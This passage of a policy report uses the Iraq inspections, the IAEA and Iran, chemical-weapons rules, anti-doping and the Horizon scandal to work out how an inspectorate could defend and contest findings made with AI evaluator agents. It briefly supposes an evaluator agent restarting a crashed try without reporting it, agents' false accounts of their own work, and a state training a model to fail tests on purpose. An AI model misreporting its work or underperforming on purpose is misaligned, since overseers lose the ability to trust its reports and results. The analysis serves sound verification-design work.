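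On 5 February Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, used satellite photographs and recordings of intercepted conversations to present the case against Iraq. Powell (2003) told the Council that "solid sources" supported every statement he made. Iraq's ambassador, Aldouri (2003), later complained that Powell had spoken for 90 minutes and he had been given seven to reply.

### The aluminium tubes

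Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres in diameter. Powell argued that they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. He acknowledged that some experts thought they were bodies for ordinary rockets, as Iraq maintained. But he said Iraq wanted the tubes made more precisely than those in comparable American rockets, and that the specifications had become stricter with each batch. He asked why anyone would go to such trouble over something that would soon blow up.

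By 27 January IAEA inspectors had visited rocket factories and stores, taken samples of tubes, interviewed staff and read contracts. ElBaradei told the Council that the tubes appeared to fit Iraq's explanation and would not suit centrifuges unless modified. He also said that Iraq had broken a UN resolution by trying to buy them, and that the investigation was still open. It remained open on 14 February, when the IAEA reported that inspectors had asked Iraq to explain the tubes' precise specifications, the point Powell had stressed.

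ElBaradei gave the explanation on 7 March. A team of specialists in making centrifuges had studied Iraq's design documents, purchase records and committee minutes. Iraqi engineers had set the original specifications before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Their copies worked badly, and several committees then changed the specifications. According to the IAEA's update that day, the team concluded that the tubes were "not likely" to have been for centrifuges and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the necessary redesign. ElBaradei promised to keep investigating.

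After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and also concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. Its conclusions appear in the *Case Study*, part of the 2005 report by the WMD Commission, which the American president had asked to explain the intelligence failure. The commission found that the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. In 2002 a CIA officer had suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the CIA declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. Some analysts dismissed Iraq's explanation as a cover story, so even evidence for rockets seemed to support their view that the tubes were for centrifuges.

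Some facts were still hard to explain. Shortly before the war, Iraq was accepting lower-quality tubes made at home while trying to buy precise ones abroad. The Survey Group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. ElBaradei's "not likely" suited that evidence better than a flat denial would have.

### The documents from Niger

On 28 January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of recent Iraqi attempts to get uranium from Africa. American intelligence about this came mainly from three reports by a foreign intelligence service. One described an agreement for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. Powell left the claim out of the nuclear part of the speech he gave eight days after Bush's.

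ElBaradei had told the Council on 27 January that he didn't have enough information and would like more. In February the United States gave the IAEA the documents behind the claim and expressed doubts about them, according to the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003). In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from the American national laboratory PNNL, an IAEA analyst recalls that the documents were about a dozen pages long. Once he had a couple of hours to sit down with them, it was obvious to him that something was wrong.

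The documents had flawed letterheads, forged signatures and the wrong titles for officials. The agreement cited an outdated law and mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The IAEA compared the documents with genuine letters from Niger's government, questioned both governments and consulted outside experts. On 7 March ElBaradei announced that the documents were "not authentic" and that the specific allegations based on them were unfounded. He added that the Agency would follow up any new evidence.

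Four days later the CIA wrote internally that it did not dispute this, and in April it recalled the three reports. An Italian journalist had given the documents to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002, and State Department analysts had raised serious doubts about them that month. The WMD Commission called the failure to check the documents sooner a major one. The Survey Group later found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

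A computer program could have spotted the wrong weekday in seconds, and an inspectorate should run such checks on every document it receives. But an honest clerk can also get a date wrong, so the error alone would not have proved forgery. ElBaradei could conclude that the documents were not authentic because his staff also had genuine letters to compare them with and answers from both governments.

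### The trucks and mobile laboratories

Powell also told the Council that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological weapons, mounted on perhaps 18 trucks and on railway cars. His main source was an Iraqi chemical engineer who claimed to have supervised one, and Powell cited three other sources in support. He showed satellite images of a munitions depot at Taji. One included a vehicle that he said was a decontamination truck and a sign of chemical weapons. In another, from 22 December, the truck was gone and UN inspectors were arriving. Powell suggested that someone had warned Iraq of the inspection.

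In his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix said that Iraq had declared the depot and would have expected a visit. The two images were taken several weeks apart, so the movement "could just as easily have been a routine activity" as an attempt to hide weapons. He added that in more than 400 inspections, UNMOVIC had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where inspectors were going. Blix didn't claim to know what the truck was for. The Survey Group later found no substantial stocks of chemical weapons in Iraq, though this doesn't show what the truck was doing there.

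Blix had to be more cautious about the mobile factories. Inspectors had searched declared and undeclared sites and seen mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. According to his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003), they had found no evidence of banned activity so far. He wanted random checks of road traffic, which would require more staff.

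Finding nothing was weak evidence, as Powell had pointed out when he asked the Council to imagine looking for 18 trucks among thousands. If a country had 100,000 trucks and inspectors searched 1,000 at random, they would have about a 17% chance of finding any of the 18.

The inspectors' doubts were justified. The engineer, whom American intelligence called Curveball, had made up his story. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) judged his reliability "highly questionable", and the WMD Commission called him a fabricator who had supplied virtually all of the intelligence on the mobile factories. Some people in the intelligence agencies had serious doubts about him before the speech, but Powell never learned of them. The speech also used information from another source whom the agencies had officially discredited almost a year earlier.

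Powell's four sources therefore offered much less confirmation than they appeared to. The commission noticed a similar effect in the president's daily intelligence briefings, where repeated reports on a subject seemed to confirm each other even when they came from one source. An inspectorate could make the same mistake if it counted the findings of five evaluator agents as independent confirmations when all five had used the same faulty test environment.

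### A finding against Iraq

In these three disputes the inspectors mostly explained why they did not support an accusation. They also issued a finding against Iraq, which is closer to what an AI inspectorate would have to defend. The Security Council had limited Iraq's missiles to a range of 150 kilometres, and Iraq had declared tests in which the Al Samoud 2 missile flew 183 kilometres and the Al Fatah flew 161.

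On 27 January Blix described the Al Samoud 2 and Al Fatah missiles as possible cases of banned systems and reported that UNMOVIC had asked Iraq to stop flight tests. UNMOVIC's specialists then spent two days reviewing the data with experts from several member states. They agreed unanimously that the Al Samoud 2 could exceed the limit, but they needed clearer data on the Al Fatah. On 14 February Blix reported that the Al Samoud 2 was banned and left the Al Fatah's status open.

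Iraqi officials argued that the Al Samoud 2 was within the limit, but Iraq then accepted the finding and began to destroy the missiles. By 7 March UNMOVIC had supervised the destruction of 34. This finding was easier to defend than most AI findings would be, because a missile's range is a physical quantity, the limit was a number, and Iraq had supplied the data. The inspectors also invited outside experts to check the calculation before they accused anyone. An AI inspectorate could likewise ask outside experts to check the evidence from a decisive test.

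### What the inspectors could say that Powell could not

Blix told the Council that inspectors must base their reports only on evidence they can themselves "examine and present publicly". Powell could not meet that standard. He told the Council that he found the satellite photographs hard to interpret and that he was no expert on centrifuge tubes. He had tried to remove doubtful material from his speech, but he depended on specialists who hadn't told him what was wrong with their evidence. Even a careful official who presents an evaluator agent's summary would be in a similar position.

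ElBaradei's staff had worked in Iraq for years before 1998. The analyst who examined the Niger documents believes this experience allowed the IAEA to tell new information from stories that were 15 years old. He recommends always considering both that a piece of information is good and that it is flawed, and then looking for the flaw, which the CIA's analysts didn't do with the tubes. He suspects the Niger documents had passed through other hands unchallenged because people in an organisation tend to shape their work to please their superiors.

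The inspectors gave prepared statements in the Council and weren't cross-examined there, but in each report they had to address what governments had said since the last one. Powell pointed to the tubes' precision on 5 February, and ElBaradei responded a month later with a history of the specifications. Repeating that the tubes were for rockets would not have answered Powell, so ElBaradei needed to know how his team had reached its conclusion.

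Both men also told the Council what they didn't know. Iraq declared that 32 tonnes of a high explosive called HMX had gone mainly to cement plants for quarrying. ElBaradei warned that the Agency might never confirm this, because explosives can't be measured after use. Blix reported that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He warned against jumping to the conclusion that they existed, but did not rule it out.

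This candour had a drawback, because Powell quoted Blix's doubts in his own case. Blix had said Iraq offered no convincing evidence that it had destroyed its anthrax, and Powell repeated this before telling the Council there was "no doubt" Iraq had biological weapons. If Blix had kept quiet about the gaps, Powell would have had less to quote, but Iraq's records would still have been incomplete, and other governments could have accused Blix of hiding that.

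The inspectors were right about Iraq in 2003, but inspectors can also miss what a state is hiding. Powell reminded the Council that in 1991 inspectors had searched Iraq's main nuclear sites and found no weapons programme, although Iraq had a large one. American intelligence agencies had underestimated it too, which helps explain why their analysts were so unwilling to believe Iraq 12 years later. People made every mistake in this story without any AI, so human judgement alone doesn't protect an accused state.

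### Why the war happened anyway

On 7 March Blix estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not weeks or years. The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March, and the war began the next day, according to Blix's *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003). Blix presented his plan for further inspections to the Council on 19 March, but the Council made no decision on it.

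This was partly because of what Powell had asked the Council to decide. He argued that Iraq had already broken Resolution 1441 by making false statements and failing to cooperate. On that view, Iraq would be in breach even if the tubes were for rockets. Blix reported on 7 March that Iraq's recent cooperation was welcome but could not be called the immediate cooperation that the resolution required. The inspectors could correct particular facts, but they could not control how much time governments allowed or what those governments treated as sufficient reason for war.

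An AI inspectorate would have the same limit. A well-defended finding might persuade undecided governments and leave an accurate record for later inquiries, but it could not stop a government that had already decided to act.

### Iran in 2025

On 9 June 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, defended a report that supported an accusation against Iran. He told the Agency's board that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites there, according to UN Geneva's *Monitoring Iran and promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy*. He said Iran had not given technically credible explanations and had tried to clean up the sites. The Agency had concluded that they were part of a structured nuclear programme in the early 2000s. Grossi could not assure the board that Iran's programme was entirely peaceful.

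The board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June, and Israel attacked the next day. Iran had called the report biased. After the attack, its parliament suspended cooperation with the IAEA, alleging that the agency had secretly passed sensitive data to Israel.

Some commentators also blamed software. The journalist Klarenberg alleged that Mosaic, which he described as a Palantir tool, had been central to the Agency's monitoring of Iran for a decade. He thought it highly probable that bad data in the system had led to unjustified inspections, and he called the board's decision a pretext for the attack. His main evidence was a 2018 Bloomberg article. It reported that a Palantir tool was at the analytical core of Mosaic, which helped inspectors map links between people, places and materials and plan unscheduled visits. An expert quoted in the article warned that false assumptions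 fed into the system could convince its users "that shadows are real".

That warning is reasonable, but it doesn't show that such an error occurred in Iran. Klarenberg also cites a 2017 IAEA document that complicates his description of Mosaic, since it lists more than 20 software projects, including systems for recording inspections. Most importantly, he identifies no statement in the 2025 report that the software produced. Software might have influenced which sites inspectors visited, but it could not have been the source of the uranium particles found there. Grossi's account to the board rested on those particles and on years of unanswered questions.

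Grossi answered the allegation at the United Nations in October 2025. Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a summary of the meeting, quotes him as rejecting the idea that the Agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform". He described AI as a way to filter and organise information such as scientific papers and industrial indicators. The Agency's men and women, he said, "inspect and draw conclusions". Because the summary was written by an AI program, anyone relying on his exact words should check them against the recording.

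Grossi's answer addresses the claim that a machine wrote the conclusions, but not whether a machine influenced them by choosing what people read, as the image-analysis tools do when they select footage for inspectors. He could have answered that question by explaining how inspectors first came to suspect the three sites, which information the software ranked highly, and how often analysts look at material it ranked low. But governments had probably supplied some of that information in confidence.

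Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official whom Gevorgyan (2026) interviewed for *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, thinks such intelligence causes political trouble. The Agency can't independently verify it, and the government that supplies it often forbids the Agency to share it with the accused state. In Rauf's view, the Agency may use it to ask questions but must get further evidence before it acts. He also says it is inaccurate to assume that the Agency's reports caused the military attacks that followed them.

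Grossi's defence did not restore access. In September 2026 he told the board that the Agency still could not verify Iran's declared nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*. Iran has refused to let inspectors into its nuclear facilities, apart from a visit to the Bushehr power plant, claiming that the Agency would pass secrets to Iran's attackers. An accurate answer about software would not have addressed that complaint.

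### Answering for an agent's finding

Suppose an official must defend a finding that a model broke into 31 of 100 practice computers. She could truthfully give Grossi's answer, that people draw the conclusions, whether her staff had checked the evidence or she had only read the agent's summary. More specific questions would reveal which had happened.

| Question from a delegate | Answer from an official who read the summary | Answer from an official whose staff checked |
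|---|---|---|
| Did the model really break in? | The agent recorded 31 successes | Inspectors replayed all 31, and 30 worked |
| Could it have found a leftover file? | The agent reported none | Inspectors searched each computer for copies of the hidden string |
| Who chose what your staff read? | The scanner | The plan required every success, and inspectors drew a random sample of the other runs |
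| What other explanation did you consider? | The summary mentions none | Inspectors tested the state's suggestion that the computers lacked current updates |
| What could still be wrong? | The agents are usually accurate | The scanner missed 10% of staged breaches, and other tools might change the score |

The official could ask the agent for better answers in the meeting, but she would be relying on its own account of its work, and Smyth and colleagues found that such accounts can be false. Her staff would need to have checked the record beforehand.

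Even the better-prepared official could not fully meet Blix's standard of presenting evidence publicly. A transcript of a successful break-in may teach others how to do it, and the practice computers have to stay secret while they are in use. As a compromise, the inspectorate could publish the rules, the counts and the known error rates, show the decisive runs to experts from the accused state and the board in a closed session, and then retire the computers it had shown.

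The official could defend a result below the limit by following ElBaradei's example. He told the Council what his inspectors had examined, reported no evidence "to date" and said the work would continue. Similarly, she could list the approaches the agents had tried and say that a better one might succeed.

She would also need permission to say that she didn't know yet. ElBaradei left the question of the tubes open at two meetings before he answered it at the third, 39 days after the first. In 2025 Israel attacked Iran only 13 days after the Agency's report on the country. If a government had raised a new technical objection to that report, and checking it had taken as long as the work on the tubes, the answer would have come after the war began.

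## How an accused state can contest a finding

A state accused of breaking an agreement will usually deny it, and other governments have little reason to believe the denial unless the state can check the evidence and point to an error. The rules that let an accused party do this are called due process. In a national court, due process protects a person from the government, but between a state and an international body it depends mostly on the terms of their agreement, because no world court automatically reviews such a body's decisions.

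An accused state needs notice of the accusation, in enough detail to answer it, and access to the evidence. It also needs a chance to reply before anyone decides, a decision-maker with no stake in the outcome, and an explanation of the decision that addresses its reply. Each of these protections is less useful without the others. For example, a month to reply doesn't help a government that knows only that its model broke into 31 of 100 practice computers, because it can't tell whether some of those successes came from leftover files. No AI agreement grants these rights, so lessons from nuclear and chemical inspections, sport or criminal courts apply only by analogy.

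### From reassurance to arbitration in the nuclear system

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement covers disputes in paragraphs 18 to 22. Under paragraph 18, the Board of Governors can call on a state to do something "essential and urgent" for verification, such as opening a building. It can do this even while a dispute-settlement procedure is under way, so a state can't keep inspectors out by starting a legal case.

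Under paragraph 19, the Board may find that the Agency "is not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons. It may then report the state to the Agency's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state doesn't correct the problem, the Board may also cut off assistance and suspend the state's membership rights. In doing so, it must consider how much assurance the safeguards have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. If a fuel assembly were missing, the state could produce shipping records or offer a new count. But the agreement doesn't define "reasonable", and paragraphs 18 to 22 give the state no right to see the Agency's evidence or receive written reasons. The state also has to reassure a board of governments, some of which may be its rivals.

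An AI agreement that copied the words "not able to verify" could expose many innocent states to action by the board. In the invented test plan, a model that beats between 12 and 28 of 100 computers gives an inconclusive result, so the inspectorate could not verify that the model lacks the banned ability. The board could then act against the state without any finding that the model was dangerous. The parties might still want such a clause, because otherwise a state could avoid action by obstructing the tests. A narrower clause would count the inspectorate's inability to verify against a state only if the state had caused it.

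Paragraph 20 lets either side ask for consultations. Under paragraph 21, a state can ask the Board to consider any question about how to interpret or apply the agreement, and the Board must invite the state to the discussion. If talks fail, paragraph 22 lets either side take the dispute to three arbitrators. The state and the Agency choose one each, and those two choose a chairman. If one side hasn't named its arbitrator within 30 days, or the two arbitrators haven't agreed on a chairman within another 30 days, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. Two of the three arbitrators must agree on any decision, which binds both sides.

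Paragraph 22 excludes from arbitration any dispute about a finding that the Board has made under paragraph 19, or about an action it has taken because of one. A state could ask arbitrators whether inspectors may read a certain record, but once the Board has found that the Agency can't rule out diversion, no arbitrator under the agreement can overturn that finding. *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements* (Fisher and Mayhew, 2023) explains that the negotiators debated this point and decided that arbitration should not weaken the Agency's power to judge non-compliance.

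The exclusion lets the Board respond quickly to a possible weapons programme, whereas choosing the arbitrators alone could take two months. But it also leaves the most serious accusation without independent review. When Fisher and Mayhew wrote, the Board had reported six states to the Security Council, and none could have used arbitration. Nobody had used it for lesser disputes either. Fisher and Mayhew warn that losing a case could damage the Agency's credibility and encourage other states to bring weak cases.

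An AI agreement could let outside arbitrators settle the facts, including whether the test followed the registered plan and whether the evidence supports the count, and leave the board to judge whether the state had broken the agreement and what to do about it. This would slow the board somewhat, so the arbitrators would need a short deadline.

### The right to comment on a chemical inspection

Every chemical weapons inspection gives the state more chances to correct the record before anyone accuses it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets the state's representatives watch everything the inspectors do and receive copies of the data they gather. The state may also check the inspectors' equipment on arrival and exclude any item that doesn't match its approved description.

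Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors must go through their preliminary findings with the state's representatives and give them a written copy, along with a list of the samples and documents the team is taking away. The head of the team signs the findings, and a representative of the state countersigns only to show that he has taken notice of them. Within 10 days the inspectors write a final report, which may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Inspectors who disagree may attach their own observations.

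The inspectors give their report to the state immediately, then send it to the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection, along with any written comments the state promptly makes. If something remains uncertain, the Director-General asks the state to clarify it. If that fails, or if the facts suggest a breach, he must inform the Executive Council, the OPCW's board of member states, without delay.

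The state may keep part of every sample or take a duplicate. When samples leave the site, at least two laboratories must analyse them, and the report must describe their equipment and methods. A state that disagrees with a result can therefore test its own sample and criticise the laboratories' methods. But the annex doesn't require the inspectors to answer the state's comments, so a good objection could appear at the end of the report without changing the findings.

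An AI inspectorate could adopt much of this. A state could compare the digital fingerprint of each evaluator agent with that of the approved version, and reject an agent that didn't match. An inspector who refused to sign could attach her reasons, as a dissenting chemical inspector can. The 24-hour deadline would be harder to copy, because a state's experts would need about 15 hours to read the transcripts of 31 break-ins, even at only half an hour each.

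### Retests and appeals in anti-doping

Sport gives accused athletes two protections that the nuclear system lacks for a finding of possible diversion. When an athlete gives a urine sample, officials divide it between two sealed bottles, A and B. If the laboratory finds a banned substance in the A sample, the athlete can ask it to test the B sample and can attend or send a representative. If the second test doesn't confirm the first, the case based on that sample ends. An international athlete who is found guilty can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, which is separate from the body that brought the case and can re-examine the facts.

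An athlete isn't proven clean when the B sample fails to confirm a positive test. In 2006 the A sample of the American sprinter Marion Jones tested positive for EPO, a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells, but her B sample didn't confirm it. The next year she admitted that she had used steroids earlier.

An inspectorate could build 200 practice computers, test the model on 100 and seal the rest for a possible retest. It would need a rule for combining the two results. The table shows how three rules would treat a model exactly at the 20% limit and two models over it, taking only chance variation into account.

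| Rule for upholding a finding | Model that would beat 20% | Model that would beat 30% | Model that would beat 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 29 of 100, with no retest | 2% of tests | 62% | 99% |
| At least 29 of 100 in both tests | 0.04% | 39% | 98% |
| At least 29 of the first 100, and 53 of 200 overall | 0.6% | 61% | 99% |

The middle rule is closest to the B-sample rule in sports, and it would miss many models that are moderately over the limit. The last rule removes most of the false findings caused by chance and misses hardly any more violations than a single test. The sports rule works better for urine because the B sample comes from the same liquid and should contain the same substance, whereas a model's score varies from one set of computers to the next.

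A retest can miss an error in the original test if it repeats the method that caused it. For example, if the agent that built the first 100 computers left copies of the hidden string in their backup files, it probably did the same in the sealed second set, so a separate team should build that set. The inspectorate would also need the same model for the retest, and a state could claim to have deleted it. The parties could require the state to keep a copy with a registered fingerprint, and agree that a missing copy doesn't cancel a finding.

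Anti-doping rules presume that an accredited laboratory followed its standards. This presumption is tolerable because the accused athlete can get the evidence needed to rebut it. The athlete can obtain the laboratory's records, and if the athlete finds a departure from the standards that could reasonably have caused the result, the anti-doping body must show that it didn't.

### When courts presumed that the computer was right

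British courts applied a similar presumption without that protection. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, sometimes reported that money was missing from a branch when it wasn't. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran local branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon data. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

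Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer had worked properly before they could rely on its output. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this common-law presumption. In the Horizon cases, a subpostmaster could see her own branch's books, but the evidence of faults lay in other branches' cases and in records held by the Post Office and its supplier. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that a number of employees knew, or should have known, that the system could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

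If the inspectorate presumed its agents correct, an accused state might struggle to show that one was wrong, because it would see its own test but not one in which the same agent had made the same mistake about another state. The inspectorate should therefore tell every accused state about known faults in the agents it used, including any corrections it has made to findings about other states.

The rise in convictions of subpostmasters was a warning. Mayer Brown counts 90 in the 11 years before 1999, or about eight a year, compared with more than 50 a year afterwards. A faulty system was one obvious explanation, though subpostmasters might also have become much less honest, or Horizon might have exposed thefts that the Post Office had previously missed. If an inspectorate began issuing six times as many findings after an update to its agents, it should rerun old cases before accusing anyone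 else.

The presumption still stood in March 2026, when the House of Lords debated a clause to remove it. The clause would have let courts admit disputed computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew it after the minister offered to work on court rules instead, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, said that courts in France, Germany and India demand more proof and still function. He said that in Germany a system must pass formal tests before anyone can rely on its output. Baroness Kidron asked how people could contest a result "without having proper access to the system".

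Ministers of both main parties have defended the presumption that computers work correctly, arguing that almost every criminal case now involves computer evidence and that removing the presumption would cause delays. Baroness Kidron quoted them in a speech that appears in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. Delay is a reasonable concern for courts that use phone records and bank statements every day, but much less so for an inspectorate that issues perhaps 200 findings a year, each of which could lead to sanctions. Such a body would have time to prove in each case that its agents had worked correctly.

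American lawmakers have not settled the question either. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that a federal committee declined in May 2026 to advance a rule on AI output that amounts to an expert's opinion, and that any such rule is more than three years away. Utah's own rule on machine-generated evidence took effect in March 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

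### What the state would need to see

To contest an agent's finding, a state would need enough of the record to check for each kind of error. The table is a proposal based on the errors in the earlier examples.

| Record | Error it could reveal | Main risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the model under test | The inspectorate tested a different version | Almost none |
| Registered plan and log of departures | Someone changed the rules after seeing results | Low, if practice computers stay secret |
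| Instructions and tools given to the model | The model had help that the clause excludes | Others learn how to get more out of a model |
| Settings, such as time limits and number of tries | The agents went beyond the agreed limits | Low |
| Transcripts of the counted break-ins | A success came from a leftover file | Teaches hacking methods and reveals tasks |
| Failed, restarted and excluded runs | The agents retried until they succeeded | Reveals more tasks |
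| Versions and error rates of scanners and judges | The inspectorate used a program with a known fault | Helps a state train a model to avoid detection |
| Reviewers' notes and refusals | An inspector had doubts that the finding leaves out | Inspectors may write less frankly |

An accused state needs records of failed runs to check whether the agents gave the model more tries than permitted. Suppose the model is permitted ten tries at each computer, and each try has a 5% chance of success. It would then break into a given computer about 40% of the time. If the agents secretly allowed 20 tries, that would rise to about 64%, and a state that received only the final transcript of each break-in could not detect the extra tries.

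Reviewers' notes are the most debatable item to disclose. Candid notes would help the state contest a finding, but inspectors may stop recording their doubts if they expect the accused government to read them. The inspectorate could keep informal discussion private and disclose the recorded reasons for signing or refusing to sign, which inspectors would write knowing that the state could challenge them.

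### Secrets and the risk of teaching the test

The inspectorate would owe secrecy to several parties. The company that built the model under test may not want its own government or any other to read everything in the record. The developers of the evaluator agents also have trade secrets, and transcripts of successful break-ins could help criminals. The IAEA's model agreement protects the inspected party's confidentiality by letting the Agency share specific information about a state only with the Board and staff who need it.

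Disclosure could also teach states how to pass. It can't help a model already tested, because a retest would require the same fingerprint, which any retraining would change. But the state could use what it learned to train its next model to fail the same kinds of task on purpose. A state might bring weak challenges just to collect test material. If the inspectorate retired all 100 practice computers after each challenge, replacing them at five hours each would take about 500 hours, or a third of one inspector's working year. The inspectorate could manage that for a few challenges a year, though new computers of the same type would still be partly predictable.

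As a compromise, an inspectorate could keep its sensitive records in a reading room at its headquarters and let the accused state's experts examine them there without making copies. This reverses a rule in the nuclear agreement, which lets a state ask the Agency to examine design information that the state considers particularly sensitive on the state's premises, as long as the information stays available for another look.

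The inspectorate would probably want those experts to have security clearance and to promise not to pass on what they read. A similar restriction causes difficulty in British immigration cases that involve secret intelligence. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence on behalf of the accused but generally can't discuss it with them afterwards. The advocate may therefore never learn of an innocent explanation the accused could have given. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that people in such cases must at least be told enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions.

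A cleared expert on AI models would face the same obstacle. She might notice that the model used an unusual command, but only its developers at home would know that it had copied the command from a file left in the test environment. The inspectorate could let her send the developers written questions after an official had removed details of the tasks. This screening would slow the process and might remove a detail the developers needed, so she should be able to appeal each deletion.

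An accused state will trust an expert it nominates more than a neutral one, but its nominee also has the strongest motive to leak. A neutral expert is less likely to leak but may work less hard for the state. The best arrangement may be to let the state's nominee into the reading room and have a neutral team run a retest, which can expose some errors without revealing any tasks to the state.

If the inspectorate had used the confidential "evaluations bot", the reading room would have no record of the evaluation and the state could ask only for a retest. The parties could avoid this by keeping an encrypted copy of the record that the state and the inspectorate can open only by joint decision.

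### One challenge from notice to ruling

In the invented case, the plan requires at least 29 break-ins for a finding, and an inspector has signed a preliminary finding of 31 out of 100. On the first day, an official gives the state the signed document, the registered plan, the model's fingerprint and a list of the 31 break-ins. An agent could assemble these papers, but the official should deliver them in person and take questions, because the state is entitled to know who is accusing it. The state agrees not to release the model until the challenge ends.

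Two cleared experts spend the next two weeks in the reading room. On day 16 the state submits all its objections together, which stops it from raising a new one each time an old one fails. It argues that some of the computers lacked current updates, so they weren't "protected" under the agreement. It also claims that one success came on an eleventh try, and that the agents gave the model a hacking program that wasn't public.

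An agent from a different developer could check the updates on all 100 computers in minutes and draft a reply, and an inspector would confirm the result on the computers themselves. Suppose they find the fault on seven computers, three of which the model had beaten. Inspectors build seven new computers and run the test on them while the state's experts watch. The model beats two, so the count falls from 31 to 30. If the inspectorate had replaced only the three computers that the model had beaten, the correction could never have raised the count, which would have favoured the state.

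The eleventh try takes more judgement. An agent could find in the log that one try crashed and that the evaluator agent restarted it without reporting the restart. The plan permits ten tries but doesn't mention crashes, so an official has to decide whether a crashed try counts. She decides that it does, because the agents were required to report every restart and didn't. The count is now 29, still just enough for a finding.

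The dispute over the hacking program is about what "public" means in the agreement. The program's maker supplies it free to anyone it approves as a security researcher. An agent could compile the facts about who can get it and draft the arguments for both readings. But the choice of reading affects which models the ban covers, so an official must give the inspectorate's view. Three outside arbitrators then rule that the program isn't public.

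At the hearing, the state's ambassador asks the inspector why she signed without noticing the program. Only she can answer, because the question is about her own judgement. An agent could write a smoother explanation, but it would not be an account of what she did. She replies that the program was on the approved list and that she hadn't checked how people obtain it.

A separate team then tests the model, without the disputed program, on the sealed set of 100 computers. The model beats 24 of them, which is inconclusive. The earlier count no longer matters because all 100 tests included a tool that the plan didn't allow. The head of the inspectorate withdraws the finding and sends a correction, with reasons, to every government that received the original. An agent could draft the correction, but the head has to sign it and explain it to the board.

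The state has not proved that its model is safe, and the inspectorate can test it again under a corrected plan. But the release is now about two months late because of a finding that was overturned on review, and the developer will want to know who will pay for the delay.

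## Whether the organisation is legally liable for a wrong finding

The developer in that invented case would probably seek compensation from the inspectorate first. International law has rules on when an organisation is responsible for its mistakes, but they were not written with AI in mind, so applying them to evaluator agents is an analogy.

### Two conditions for responsibility

The main statement of those rules is the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011). The Commission is a group of legal experts who draft rules of international law for the United Nations. Its articles are not a treaty. That year the Commission recommended that the General Assembly later consider a convention based on them, but governments have not concluded one.

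Lawyers can also dispute the articles' authority. The International Law Commission acknowledged having little practice to work from, partly because organisations rarely take their disputes to outside judges. It said that the articles do not necessarily have the same authority as its rules for states. The French lawyer Alain Pellet criticises the Commission for following those rules too closely, since "international organizations are definitely not states". An inspectorate's lawyers could use this criticism, although they would struggle to find a better starting point than the articles.

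Under Article 4, an organisation is responsible if the law attributes an act or omission to it and that conduct breaches an international obligation it owes. Material damage is not always necessary, so a state could complain about a false accusation that did it no material harm, but only if the inspectorate had broken an obligation by making it.

A signed finding is easy to attribute to the organisation. Under Article 6, the conduct of officials performing their functions counts as the organisation's, whatever their rank. The same is true of its organs, such as a board of states, so a board's non-compliance decision is also the organisation's act. Under Article 8, this holds even if an official disobeys instructions, as long as she acts in her official capacity and within the organisation's overall functions. An inspectorate therefore could not deny that a finding was its own act just because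 the inspector had signed it without the checks its manual required.

### Why an honest mistake may breach nothing

The second condition is harder to meet. The articles do not cover harm from lawful acts, so a state can't claim compensation merely because a finding was wrong and expensive. It has to identify an obligation the inspectorate broke.

Even if nobody makes a mistake, the hypothetical test plan would produce a false finding against a model just under the limit in almost 2% of tests. The parties accepted that risk when they adopted the plan. If the inspectors and agents followed the plan, the inspectorate did what it promised, even though its finding was wrong.

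The parties could add a duty of care, such as a promise to take reasonable steps to verify every finding before issuing it. Arbitrators would then ask what a careful inspectorate would have done. The parties could also require every test to follow the registered plan exactly. Any departure would then be a breach even if nobody had been careless, because under Article 10 a breach depends only on whether the organisation did what the obligation required. The table applies these two duties to four wrong findings.

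| Cause of the wrong finding | Duty of reasonable care | Duty to follow the plan exactly |
|---|---|---|
| A model just under the limit beat 29 computers by chance | No breach | No breach |
| The agents used a program that was not public, although an inspector had carefully checked who could obtain it | Probably no breach | Breach |
| A success came from a leftover file that nobody had looked for | Breach | Breach if the plan required clean computers |
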